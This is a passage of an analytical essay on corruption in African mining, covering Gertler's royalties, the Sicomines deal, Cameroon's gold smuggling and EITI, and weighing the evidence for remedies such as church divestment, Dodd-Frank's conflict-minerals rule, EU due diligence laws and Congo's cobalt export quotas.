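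Those royalties now complicate an American plan to get more Congolese minerals. Orion CMC, a consortium backed by the US government, agreed in February to buy 40% of Glencore's holdings in the same two mines. The Monexus' *The Royalty That Will Not Die* (2026), an unsigned article based mostly on other reports, puts the royalty on one of the mines at about 2.5% of net revenue. It says Glencore has paid in euros since 2018 to keep the money out of the American banking system. By October the sale was nearly complete, according to MiningMX's *US-backed group nears completion of Glencore Congo mine deal* (2026).

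Congo's current government has its own reasons to help Gertler. The Monexus reports that in 2022 he agreed to return mining and oil assets worth about $2 billion, and that Congo promised to help him get the sanctions lifted. President Félix Tshisekedi has since lobbied Washington to resolve the dispute over the royalties, according to Billionaires.Africa. Tshisekedi may just want to remove an obstacle to investment, but his lobbying makes it hard to describe Congo only as Gertler's victim.

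### Sicomines, the Chinese deal

The best-known Chinese mining deal in Africa created Sicomines, a copper and cobalt venture near Kolwezi. In 2008 Congo gave 68% of it to a group of Chinese companies led by China Railway and Sinohydro, while Congo's state mining company, Gécamines, kept 32%. The Chinese side promised to finance the mine, along with roads, hospitals and other public works, and would be repaid from the mine's profits, which Congo agreed not to tax. After the IMF objected to the debt Congo was taking on, the two sides cut the promised public works from $6 billion to $3 billion.

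In February 2023 Congo's state auditor reported that the Chinese companies had spent only $822 million on public works. It wanted the total raised to $20 billion. China's embassy dismissed the report as prejudiced. In March 2024 the two sides revised the agreement and raised the commitment to as much as $7 billion, including what the companies had already spent. Congo also gained a royalty of 1.2% of sales and the right to sell 32% of the output itself.

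The new terms are better for Congo, but the yearly payments, planned at $324 million until 2040, depend on the price of copper. Congo will therefore receive less when copper is cheap, which is also when its other income falls. The Chinese companies also kept their 68% share and their tax exemption.

There is some evidence of bribery in this case too, apart from the bad contract, which weak negotiators could have signed honestly. In 2021 journalists and The Sentry, an American investigative group, examined leaked records from a Congolese bank and reported that tens of millions of dollars from Chinese companies involved in the venture had passed through a shell company, much of it to people and businesses close to Kabila. No court has tested the allegation. If this is true, the Chinese companies used much the same method as Gertler allegedly did, and dealt with some of the same people.

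### Whether Chinese owners are worse

Chinese companies dominate mining in Congo, as MiningMX notes, so AFP was right to see China as the largest foreign presence there. Convictions can't show whether Chinese companies are also more corrupt than others. The United States, Britain and Switzerland prosecute companies that bribe foreign officials, but China has hardly ever brought a case since making such bribery a crime in 2011, so a list of convictions may understate corruption by Chinese companies.

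In 2017 a New York jury convicted Mahmoud Thiam, a former mining minister of Guinea, of laundering $8.5 million in bribes from executives of a Chinese conglomerate. In return he had helped the conglomerate win rights over much of the country's mining. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. American prosecutors could prosecute Thiam fairly easily because he was a US citizen who had spent some of the money in New York, but a minister who kept his bribes in Guinea might never have faced a court.

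The closest thing to a systematic comparison is a study of aid. *Chinese Aid and Local Corruption* (2018), by the economists Ann-Sofie Isaksson and Andreas Kotsadam, uses surveys of almost 100,000 people in 29 African countries to compare people living near active Chinese aid projects with people living near sites where projects had not yet started. Those near active projects were more likely to report paying bribes. Isaksson and Kotsadam found no such consistent effect around World Bank projects.

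This counts against Chinese projects, but roads built with Chinese aid and mines are paid for by different parties and give different officials the chance to take bribes. The World Bank also imposes checks on its contractors that private Western mining companies don't face. A fair test would compare bribery around Chinese-owned mines and Canadian, Swiss or Australian mines of the same kind and age. AFP's "foremost" is a reasonable description of China's share of the business, but without that comparison it is unproven that Chinese interests are the most to blame for corruption.

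### Bribes in the towns around a mine

Corruption in African mining includes small bribes as well as large ones to ministers. *Mining and Local Corruption in Africa* (2017), by Carl Henrik Knutsen, Andreas Kotsadam, Eivind Hammersmark Olsen and Tore Wig, studies the small ones. It uses four rounds of Afrobarometer, a survey that asks people whether they have had to bribe officials, for instance to get a document or avoid trouble with the police. It matches about 90,000 respondents to the locations of about 500 industrial mines.

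Knutsen and colleagues also looked at places where a mine would open after the survey. They did this because mining companies may choose certain kinds of places, which would make a simple comparison of places with and without mines misleading. People near future mines reported less bribery than average, so companies seem to have picked less corrupt areas. People near open mines reported more bribery than people near future mines, which suggests that the mines caused the increase.

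They think mining income gives local officials both a reason and an opportunity to ask for more in bribes. A trader with customers from the mine has more to lose if a policeman closes her stall, and more money to pay him. If so, local officials would be starting the corruption, and no foreign manager would have to pay a bribe.

Afrobarometer interviews different people in each survey, so reported bribery in a town may rise partly because newcomers with more money have moved in. People may also hide the bribes they pay, or become more willing to talk about them when a mine makes corruption a local issue. The study covers only industrial mines and measures everyday bribes, and it can't show how often companies pay for licences or whether some owners cause more bribery than others.

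### Cameroon's own mines

Cameroon, where Leo made his remark, has little industrial mining. It produces oil and gas, but its main mineral is gold, which artisanal miners and small mechanised operators dig mostly in the east. It also quarries limestone and sand, and companies have spent years preparing large bauxite and iron-ore mines. Cameroon produces no rare earths or cobalt. It has a large cobalt and nickel deposit at Nkamouna, in the south-east, but the American company that held the rights never built a mine there.

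Much of Cameroon's gold leaves the country unrecorded. Cameroon declared exports of about 22 kilograms in 2023, while importing countries, mainly the United Arab Emirates, recorded about 15 tonnes from Cameroon, nearly 700 times as much. The 15 tonnes were worth more than $900 million at that year's prices. Both weights come from Cameroon's own report to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international body that sets rules for publishing information about oil, gas and mining.

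Cameroonian miners may not have dug all 15 tonnes, since smugglers may have brought some of the gold from the neighbouring Central African Republic or declared a false origin in Dubai. But the government was clearly failing to tax a very large trade passing through its territory, and customs officers can't have missed all of it by accident.

Cameroonians and foreigners run parts of the gold business together. The law reserved artisanal permits for citizens, so foreign operators, many of them Chinese, brought excavators and worked through Cameroonian permit holders. The operators paid them a fee and kept the gold. The mining left villagers with open pits, some of which filled with water, and people drowned in them.

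EITI is meant to expose losses like these. In each member country, companies report what they paid the government and the government reports what it received. An independent specialist compares the two and publishes the differences. Members must also disclose licences, contracts and the real owners of companies. The comparison works well for finding taxes that companies paid but the treasury never received. It can't detect bribes, because neither side reports them, or profit that a company has already moved abroad. The report revealed Cameroon's gold gap only because it also used importers' records.

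Each national committee has to include independent civil society groups, which can question the figures. EITI's board suspended Cameroon in early 2024 because the government had not met the requirement on civil society, and the suspension was still in force in 2025. A suspended country is expected to keep publishing reports, and after a new assessment the board can lift the suspension or expel the country.

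Cameroon also scores poorly in Transparency International's corruption index for 2025, ranking 142nd of 182 countries with 26 points out of 100, according to Fides News Agency's *Pope Leo to the authorities in Cameroon* (2026). The index measures how corrupt experts and businesspeople think a country's public sector is. It therefore covers Cameroonian oil officials who take bribes, but not the foreign traders who deliver them. Switzerland, where Glencore withdrew much of the cash for its bribes, always scores well.

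### Who pays and who sells

AFP's account mostly blames foreigners for corruption, while AP's report from Yaoundé mostly blames African governments, but bribery requires both a payer and an official. In a corrupt oil sale, for example, a trader in London must be willing to pay and an official in Yaoundé must have the power to allocate the cargo.

Foreign companies bring money for bribes that local officials could not easily supply. It came from Switzerland, New York and London, often through companies registered where owners can hide their names. Foreign bribes can also defeat honest policies. Fraser describes a 2012 email showing that officials at Nigeria's state oil company were under pressure to give more oil to local traders. Glencore bribed them to favour it instead, so Nigerian businesses lost contracts their government wanted them to have. That case too concerned oil, but an African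 minister trying to favour local mining firms would face the same problem.

Other losses don't involve bribes from foreigners. The Carter Center, an American group, reported in 2017 that it could not reliably trace about $750 million of the $1.1 billion that Gécamines, the Congolese state mining company, had earned from its partnerships between 2011 and 2014. The foreign partners had paid, and the money went missing on the Congolese side. Gécamines rejected the findings. Companies can also use transfer pricing to take money from a country whose officials are honest but don't have the staff to check the prices.

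The evidence against both sides is clearest when a state sells mining licences and shares. In Simandou, the Thiam case and the Congolese sales, investigators described a foreign buyer paying someone close to power to secure the deal, but the authorities rarely punished both. American, British and Swiss authorities have fined Glencore without naming the officials it bribed. In the Thiam case, Guinea's minister went to prison, but the Chinese conglomerate did not face trial with him.

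The Congolese public may not get back the money it lost. Glencore agreed in December 2022 to pay Congo's government $180 million over its past conduct, but the $150 million that Swiss prosecutors took over the 2011 share sale went to the Swiss treasury. Congolese groups have asked for at least part of that $150 million, and a Swiss legislator has taken up their demand, according to Swissinfo.

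## Which remedies have worked

Fines for bribery come years after the deal and seldom compensate the people who live beside the mine. Campaigners and governments have therefore tried to pressure the investors who finance mining, the firms that buy the metal and the officials who control exports. If a remedy reduces demand for ore, artisanal miners usually lose income first, because they live on what they dig each day, while a large company can store its ore and wait for a better price.

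### What the divestment platform asks of its members

Divestment means selling, or refusing to buy, investments in an industry on ethical grounds. The church network Iglesias y Minería launched its Platform for Divestment from Mining on 20 March 2026, at the Vatican press conference where Cardinal Ramazzini spoke about Guatemala. Reuters' *Vatican launches project encouraging disinvestment from mining sector* (2026) reports that the Vatican had not backed such an initiative on mining before, though in 2020 it had urged Catholics to divest from fossil fuels and arms. The article lists no platform members and names no mining company as a target.

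CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development agencies, says more than 35 faith-based organisations support the platform, while other accounts put the number at about 40. The Maryknoll Office for Global Concerns' *Platform for Mining Divestment* (2026) lists CIDSE, the World Council of Churches, Caritas Internationalis and Pax Christi International among the supporters.

Iglesias y Minería's *Plataforma por la Desinversión en Minería* (2026) commits members to write or revise a code for ethical investment, review their links with commercial banks and be ready to divest. A leaflet from Iglesias y Minería sets out four steps. An organisation attends talks and learns how banks and mines are connected at the first step, and sells its mining investments only at the last. *Primer encuentro de la Plataforma por la desinversión en minería* (Lelièvre, 2026) adds that each organisation chooses its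 own investments, and that the ideas discussed at the first meeting were still under consultation. The speakers at the launch set no target for how much money should move, according to RNS's *Vatican calls for divestment from mining, citing harm to poor communities*.

The network has also not made clear which investments members should sell. It treats any investment in mining as unethical in one passage of its founding document, but in another it wants members to leave projects that damage the environment and violate rights in the global South. It also draws on guidelines that Latin American bishops issued in 2025, which Gómez Ruiz describes as "not a rejection of all mining activity". A diocesan treasurer with shares in a fairly well-run copper company could reasonably decide from the document either to sell them or to keep them.

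The platform does not bind the Holy See. The Vatican's own investment policy, which began a five-year trial in September 2022, bans investments in areas such as weapons, gambling and pornography. It only discourages "speculative investments" in oil and mining, according to America (2022), a Jesuit magazine. When a reporter asked Cardinal Baggio whether the Vatican had held mining shares, he said he didn't know, but that anyone launching such a campaign must "also look in one's home" (Newsday, 2026). The trial ends in 2027, when the Vatican could ban the oil and mining investments it now discourages.

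### Whether selling shares changes a mine

The divestment campaign has two aims, which need different evidence. Baggio called divestment an act of consistency with the faith, and a convent that only wants to stop profiting from harm succeeds as soon as it sells. But the officials at the launch also told Reuters that companies would have to treat workers justly and protect the environment or risk losing investment, and economists have tested that kind of claim.

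When a convent sells shares in a company, another investor buys them, and the company neither gains nor loses money. Selling can hurt the company only if enough people do it to lower the share price. The company must then offer investors a higher return to raise new money. This return is called the cost of capital, and the higher it is, the fewer new projects are worth building.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, derived a formula for how much divestment raises the cost of capital. It depends on how much of the market ethical investors own, how many firms they avoid, and how closely those firms' shares move with the rest of the market. If they move closely together, other investors will buy the unwanted shares at a tiny discount. In the United States, where ethical investors own less than 2% of the stock market and avoid about a quarter of firms, the cost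 of capital rises by 0.0044 percentage points. A company raising $1 billion would pay an extra $44,000 a year, which would not stop it building a mine.

Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that ethical investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to make a significant difference. They also found that joining or leaving a large ethical share index had little effect on companies' share prices. Catholic investors could not come near 80%. RNS cites an estimate that the dioceses and congregations that have attended summits on ethical investing hold $1.75 trillion. Even if all of it were in shares, that would be less than 2% of the world's stock markets.

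Other research finds a bigger difference in the cost of capital between clean and dirty companies. *Climate Capitalists* (Oh, Huber and Gormsen, 2025) uses companies' own estimates of their cost of capital. Since 2016, clean companies' estimates have been about one percentage point lower than dirty companies', a gap more than 200 times the effect that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated. But governments also became more worried about the climate in those years, so investors may have been responding to the prospect of new laws.

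Norway's oil fund, the largest fund of its kind, offers a more direct test because it publishes the names of the companies it excludes. It excluded 189 companies between 2004 and 2021, and has reversed about one in seven of those exclusions. *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) found that the excluded shares earned about 5% more than expected, which suggests investors had wanted a discount to hold them. It found no evidence that the fund had caused this, as many other institutions avoid the same companies.

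Divestment could even make companies behave worse. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that polluting firms polluted more when their financing became more expensive, while cheaper financing did little to improve firms that were already clean. Hartzmark and Shue explain in an article for PRI, an investor network, that a firm close to bankruptcy needs cash quickly and neglects the long term. A mining company in that position might put off repairs to a tailings dam, though their research is not specifically about mines.

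Supporters of divestment can reply by citing *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble if investors' beliefs tip* (2019), which simulates a financial market. In the simulation, investors who sell fossil-fuel shares on moral grounds lead others to expect strict climate laws, and the others then sell to avoid losses. This effect depends on investors finding strict laws credible. Governments have promised to phase out fossil fuels, but they want more copper, so investors have little reason to expect laws that would make copper mines worthless.

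If divestment worked only through share prices, it would do very little. The platform also wants to approach banks, which may be more promising because a mine in a poor country has fewer possible lenders than a listed company has possible shareholders. However, Berk and van Binsbergen expect somebody to finance any project that looks profitable. Divestment would do little harm to artisanal miners, since it does not reduce demand for ore, but it would also do little to help them, since nobody owns shares in their hand-dug pits.

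### Staying in as a shareholder

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares and voting them. After the Brumadinho disaster in 2019, the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds did something similar. They led the investors who helped develop a global safety standard for tailings dams, according to the Church of England's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings*. ICMM, the mining industry council, promised that its members would meet the standard at their most dangerous dams by August 2023 and at the rest by August 2025.

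By the final deadline, 67% of the members' 836 tailings facilities fully met the standard, and the other 276 or so met it partly (Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025)). The companies supplied these figures themselves, and meeting the standard does not prove that a dam will hold. Still, mining companies had no common standard for these dams before 2020, and the investors got one with deadlines that outsiders can check.

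Investors can put pressure only on companies whose shares they own. In January 2024 the Church of England said that 77 mining companies, which together made up just over half the market value of all listed mining companies, had committed to the standard. It also published the names of 126 smaller companies that had not. The Chinese state company behind the 2025 dam failure in Zambia is not an ICMM member, and European pension funds have no say over government-controlled companies.

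Shareholders who stay may also be too patient. A fund that never sells gives managers little to fear, so the Anglican and Catholic approaches could reinforce each other if one group of churches used its votes while another threatened to sell. But the platform's members would have to say what a company could do to make them invest again, and so far they haven't.

### The American conflict-minerals rule

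Under supply-chain due diligence, a company that finds abuse among its suppliers is supposed to correct the problem or buy elsewhere. The best-studied example is section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that the US Congress passed in July 2010.

Section 1502 covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, but not cobalt. A company listed in the United States must find out whether any of these metals in its products came from Congo or the nine countries around it. If they may have, it must investigate the supply chain and publish a report. The law relies on embarrassment rather than a ban on buying from militias, and a company could avoid embarrassment most cheaply by not buying from Congo at all.

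Many buyers did that before the detailed rule existed. In September 2010 President Kabila suspended artisanal mining in three eastern provinces for six months, partly in response to the law. In April 2011, just after he lifted the suspension, electronics companies stopped accepting metal from smelters that could not show where their ore came from. Hardly any mine in the region could prove the origin of its ore, so the legal trade almost stopped.

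In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea compared infant deaths in Congolese villages near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines with those in other villages, before and after the law. They matched mothers' birth histories from a national health survey to the locations of mines. Near the affected mines, infant deaths rose from about 60 per 1,000 births to 146, an increase of 143%. Mothers there also seemed to use less health care for their infants, as one would expect if families had lost their income.

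Violence increased too. Parker and Bryce Vadheim found in 2017 that armed groups looted civilians more often after the policy took effect, and that battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. The boycott hardly affected gold, which is easy to smuggle, so a militia that has lost its tax on tin can take a gold mine or rob villagers instead. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt studied a longer period in *More legislation, more violence?* (2018). They estimated that the law had increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and riots by 28% in territories with an average number of gold mines.

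Defenders of the law have several replies:

- Kabila's suspension and the electronics companies' decision caused much of the damage, and Congress ordered neither. The studies mostly measure all three together.
- M23's first rebellion broke out in 2012, so some of the violence may have had nothing to do with minerals policy.
- The health survey included few births near the affected mines, so the 143% is imprecise.
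- The trade recovered when an industry scheme began tagging sacks of ore at the mine. In surveys by IPIS, the Belgian research institute, about four-fifths of tin, tantalum and tungsten miners worked at sites with no reported armed interference by the middle of the decade.

The first reply is fair to Congress but does not justify the remedy, because a law that relies on embarrassing companies must allow for how they will behave when nervous. The last reply is the most important, since it suggests that the harm was part of a transition. But armed groups left some mines because the army drove them out, and tagging did not stop them coming back. Industry schemes had covered mines at Rubaya, and M23 still took the town in 2024. In October that year, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in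 eastern Congo.

Due diligence probably does help companies know their smelters better, but it has not been able to trace ore smuggled into Rwanda. The burden of the boycott fell on miners and their families, while phone buyers would not have noticed the cost of better checks.

### Europe's rules, mostly still to come

The European Union has tried to avoid the American mistake by covering risky areas anywhere in the world, so that companies gain less by avoiding Congo. Only one of its three main laws on the subject was fully in force in late 2026.

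| European law | Which companies | What it covers | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict Minerals Regulation (2017) | Importers of ores and metals above set amounts | Tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold | Since January 2021 |
| Batteries Regulation (2023) | Larger firms that sell batteries in the EU | Cobalt, lithium, nickel and natural graphite | August 2027, after a two-year delay |
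| Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024) | Firms with over 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion in sales | Human rights and environmental harm of all kinds | July 2029 |

The regulation already in force does not cover finished goods. A company can therefore import a server full of tantalum capacitors without the checks that a European smelter must make when it imports Congolese tantalum ore.

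The directive on due diligence would have closed much of that gap, because it applies to every kind of product. After complaints about paperwork, EU governments and the European Parliament cut it back in early 2026. It no longer covers all companies with more than 1,000 employees, as originally planned, and it no longer gives victims a common European right to sue. Victims must now rely on national laws, which differ. The directive still covers the largest technology companies, so it could matter for AI hardware, but nobody can judge its results before 2029.

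The batteries regulation will be the first real European test of a remedy for cobalt. It is meant to get companies to work with suppliers to reduce harm and to drop them only as a last resort, but a battery maker with a cobalt-free alternative may prefer to drop its cobalt suppliers without trying to work with them first.

### Congo closes the tap

Congo's government relied on its share of the cobalt market rather than on buyers' ethical concerns. It banned cobalt exports in February 2025, after a glut had driven the price close to a nine-year low. It extended the ban in June and replaced it on 16 October with quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes in both 2026 and 2027. Companies could carry their unused 2025 quotas into early 2026.

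The price more than doubled, as the government had hoped. A rough calculation of what that was worth uses the world metal price for all the cobalt and Congo's royalty of 10% of sales.

| Year | Cobalt shipped (tonnes) | Price per tonne | Value | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 220,000 | $24,000 | $5.3 billion | $530 million |
| 2025 | 44,500 | $24,000 | $1.1 billion | $110 million |
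| 2026, full annual quota | 96,600 | $55,000 | $5.3 billion | $530 million |

Congo can therefore earn about as much as before from less than half the cobalt. The real gain may be larger, because most of its exports are half-processed and used to sell at a steep discount to metal. But the treasury gave up roughly $420 million in royalties in 2025. The quotas also have to outlast a large stockpile. In 2025, Congo's mines produced perhaps 150,000 tonnes more than they shipped, which is more than the quotas allow them to export in a year and a half.

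The policy gave people near the mines no relief from the dust, and it treated large and small producers very differently. The government based quotas mainly on past exports, and the Chinese company CMOC and Glencore together received 54,000 tonnes for 2026, which they could sell at the new price. Small producers in Kolwezi could sell only to traders who had a way to export the ore, and traders without a quota had no reason to pay more.

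A quota is also worth a lot of money to whoever gets it. If the export price has risen by $31,000 a tonne, permission to ship 1,000 tonnes is worth up to $31 million to a company with ore in its warehouse. The officials who allocate quotas now have the kind of power that companies bribed Congolese officials to use on their behalf in the past.

The greatest danger for Congo is that by keeping the price of cobalt high, it loses customers to cobalt-free batteries or to Indonesia. After several good years, it would then have a smaller market for its cobalt and would need copper to replace the lost income.

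### Indonesia's nickel

African ministers who want local processing often point to Indonesia, which stopped exporting raw nickel ore in January 2020 after an earlier, partial ban. Chinese companies that needed the ore built smelters there. Indonesia's exports of processed nickel rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022, according to its government. Hardly any other country has built an industry so quickly with an export ban.

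Unlike most African countries, Indonesia had the world's largest nickel reserves, so buyers could not easily go elsewhere, and plenty of coal to power the smelters. Burning the coal also made Indonesian nickel some of the most polluting in the world to produce. Chinese companies control about three-quarters of the refining capacity, and the government gave many of them long tax holidays, so much of the $30 billion never reached Indonesians. In December 2023 an explosion at a Chinese-owned smelter on Sulawesi killed 21 workers.

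Indonesia's new smelters produced so much nickel that the average price fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and mines in Australia and New Caledonia closed, which hurt workers there. An African government that copied the ban for cobalt or lithium would still have to find enough electricity for processing. Indonesia did least well at meeting the condition Ilan Goldfajn put to the pope, that countries add value locally "in the right way", with proper standards (Biller and Winfield).

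### Safer pits, prosecutions and fewer tonnes

Formalising an artisanal mine means giving its miners a legal place to dig, with safety rules and a known buyer. A well-documented trial ran at Mutoshi, near Kolwezi, from 2018 to 2020. The mining company Chemaf let a cooperative use part of its concession, the trading company Trafigura bought the ore, and Pact, an American charity, oversaw working conditions. Machines dug shallow pits so that miners did not have to tunnel, and guards kept children out. About 5,000 people worked there until the companies stopped the project during the pandemic.

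Formalisation directly addresses collapses and child labour, and it is the only remedy here that starts by protecting the miners' income. But it does not protect a child who moves to an unfenced pit down the road, and companies hold most of the good deposits. The Congolese state has been slow to expand it. Its buying company for artisanal cobalt, founded in 2019, presented its first 1,000 tonnes of traceable cobalt, about 1% of a year's export quota, in November 2025. The next month the mines minister suspended plants and traders handling artisanal copper and cobalt while officials checked their sources, which left diggers with fewer buyers.

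There is some evidence that prosecuting bribery helps people near the mines. *Reversing the Resource Curse* (2024), by Hans Christensen, Mark Maffett and Thomas Rauter, uses satellite images of lights at night to measure economic activity in Africa. After the United States began enforcing its foreign bribery law more strictly in the mid-2000s, the lights grew brighter around mines and oil fields whose owners were subject to that law, compared with other sites. The lights do not show who got the money, and the law does not cover every company.

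The United States has since become less willing to prosecute. President Trump paused enforcement in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it in June with a narrower focus on cases that involve criminal cartels or hurt American companies. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025. Several former Glencore employees are due to go on trial in London in 2027 over alleged bribes for oil, some of it from Cameroon. Prosecution does not harm artisanal miners, but it does little about Chinese companies unless they have a connection to the countries that prosecute.

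Recycling replaces some mining, but only with metal from discarded products. An electric-car battery sold today will not reach a recycler for ten or fifteen years. The IEA estimated in 2024 that recycling could reduce the need for newly mined copper and cobalt by about 40% by 2050, if countries keep their climate promises. From 2031, European law will require at least 16% of the cobalt in new car batteries to be recycled. Recycling does not help the children working in pits now, and if it succeeds, it will slowly shrink the market their parents depend on.

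Cobalt-free batteries have cut cobalt demand more than any campaign has. Lithium iron phosphate batteries now supply about half of the world's electric-car market, mainly because they are cheaper. But switching to them does not clean up existing mines, and it shifts some of the digging to lithium and phosphate. Weaker demand for cobalt can also hurt the people who mine it. When cobalt was cheap in 2023 and 2024, many artisanal miners in Congo stopped digging for it. Some switched to copper ore, and families without that option lost the income.

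### What would count as proof

Few supporters of these remedies have said in advance what would show that they work. ICMM did, by setting a deadline for tailings dams, so outsiders can tell that a third of the dams missed it. A fair test of the other remedies has to start from what their supporters want.

Evidence for divestment would be a mining company that repaired its dams or compensated a village after church investors left, while similar companies whose investors stayed did nothing. Evidence for keeping shares would be fewer dam failures at the companies investors pressure than at those they can't influence. Advocates of due diligence need to show that ore from M23's mines sells at a heavy discount while miners at legal sites earn more. If both groups of miners earn less, the checks are again having the effect of a boycott.

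Congo's government would probably accept a simpler measure, which is whether cobalt brings in more money over five years with the quotas than without them, counting the year of lost sales. Growth, jobs and taxes would satisfy development banks and mining companies, but Leo would also want the poorest people near the mine to be better off.

A study could persuade most of them if it recorded the incomes, health and infant deaths of families near a mine before a remedy began, did the same in similar places without the remedy, and returned to both several years later. Parker and his colleagues had to reconstruct this comparison for Dodd-Frank afterwards, from a survey designed for another purpose. Europe's cobalt rules take effect in August 2027, so there is still time to interview families around Kolwezi before then.
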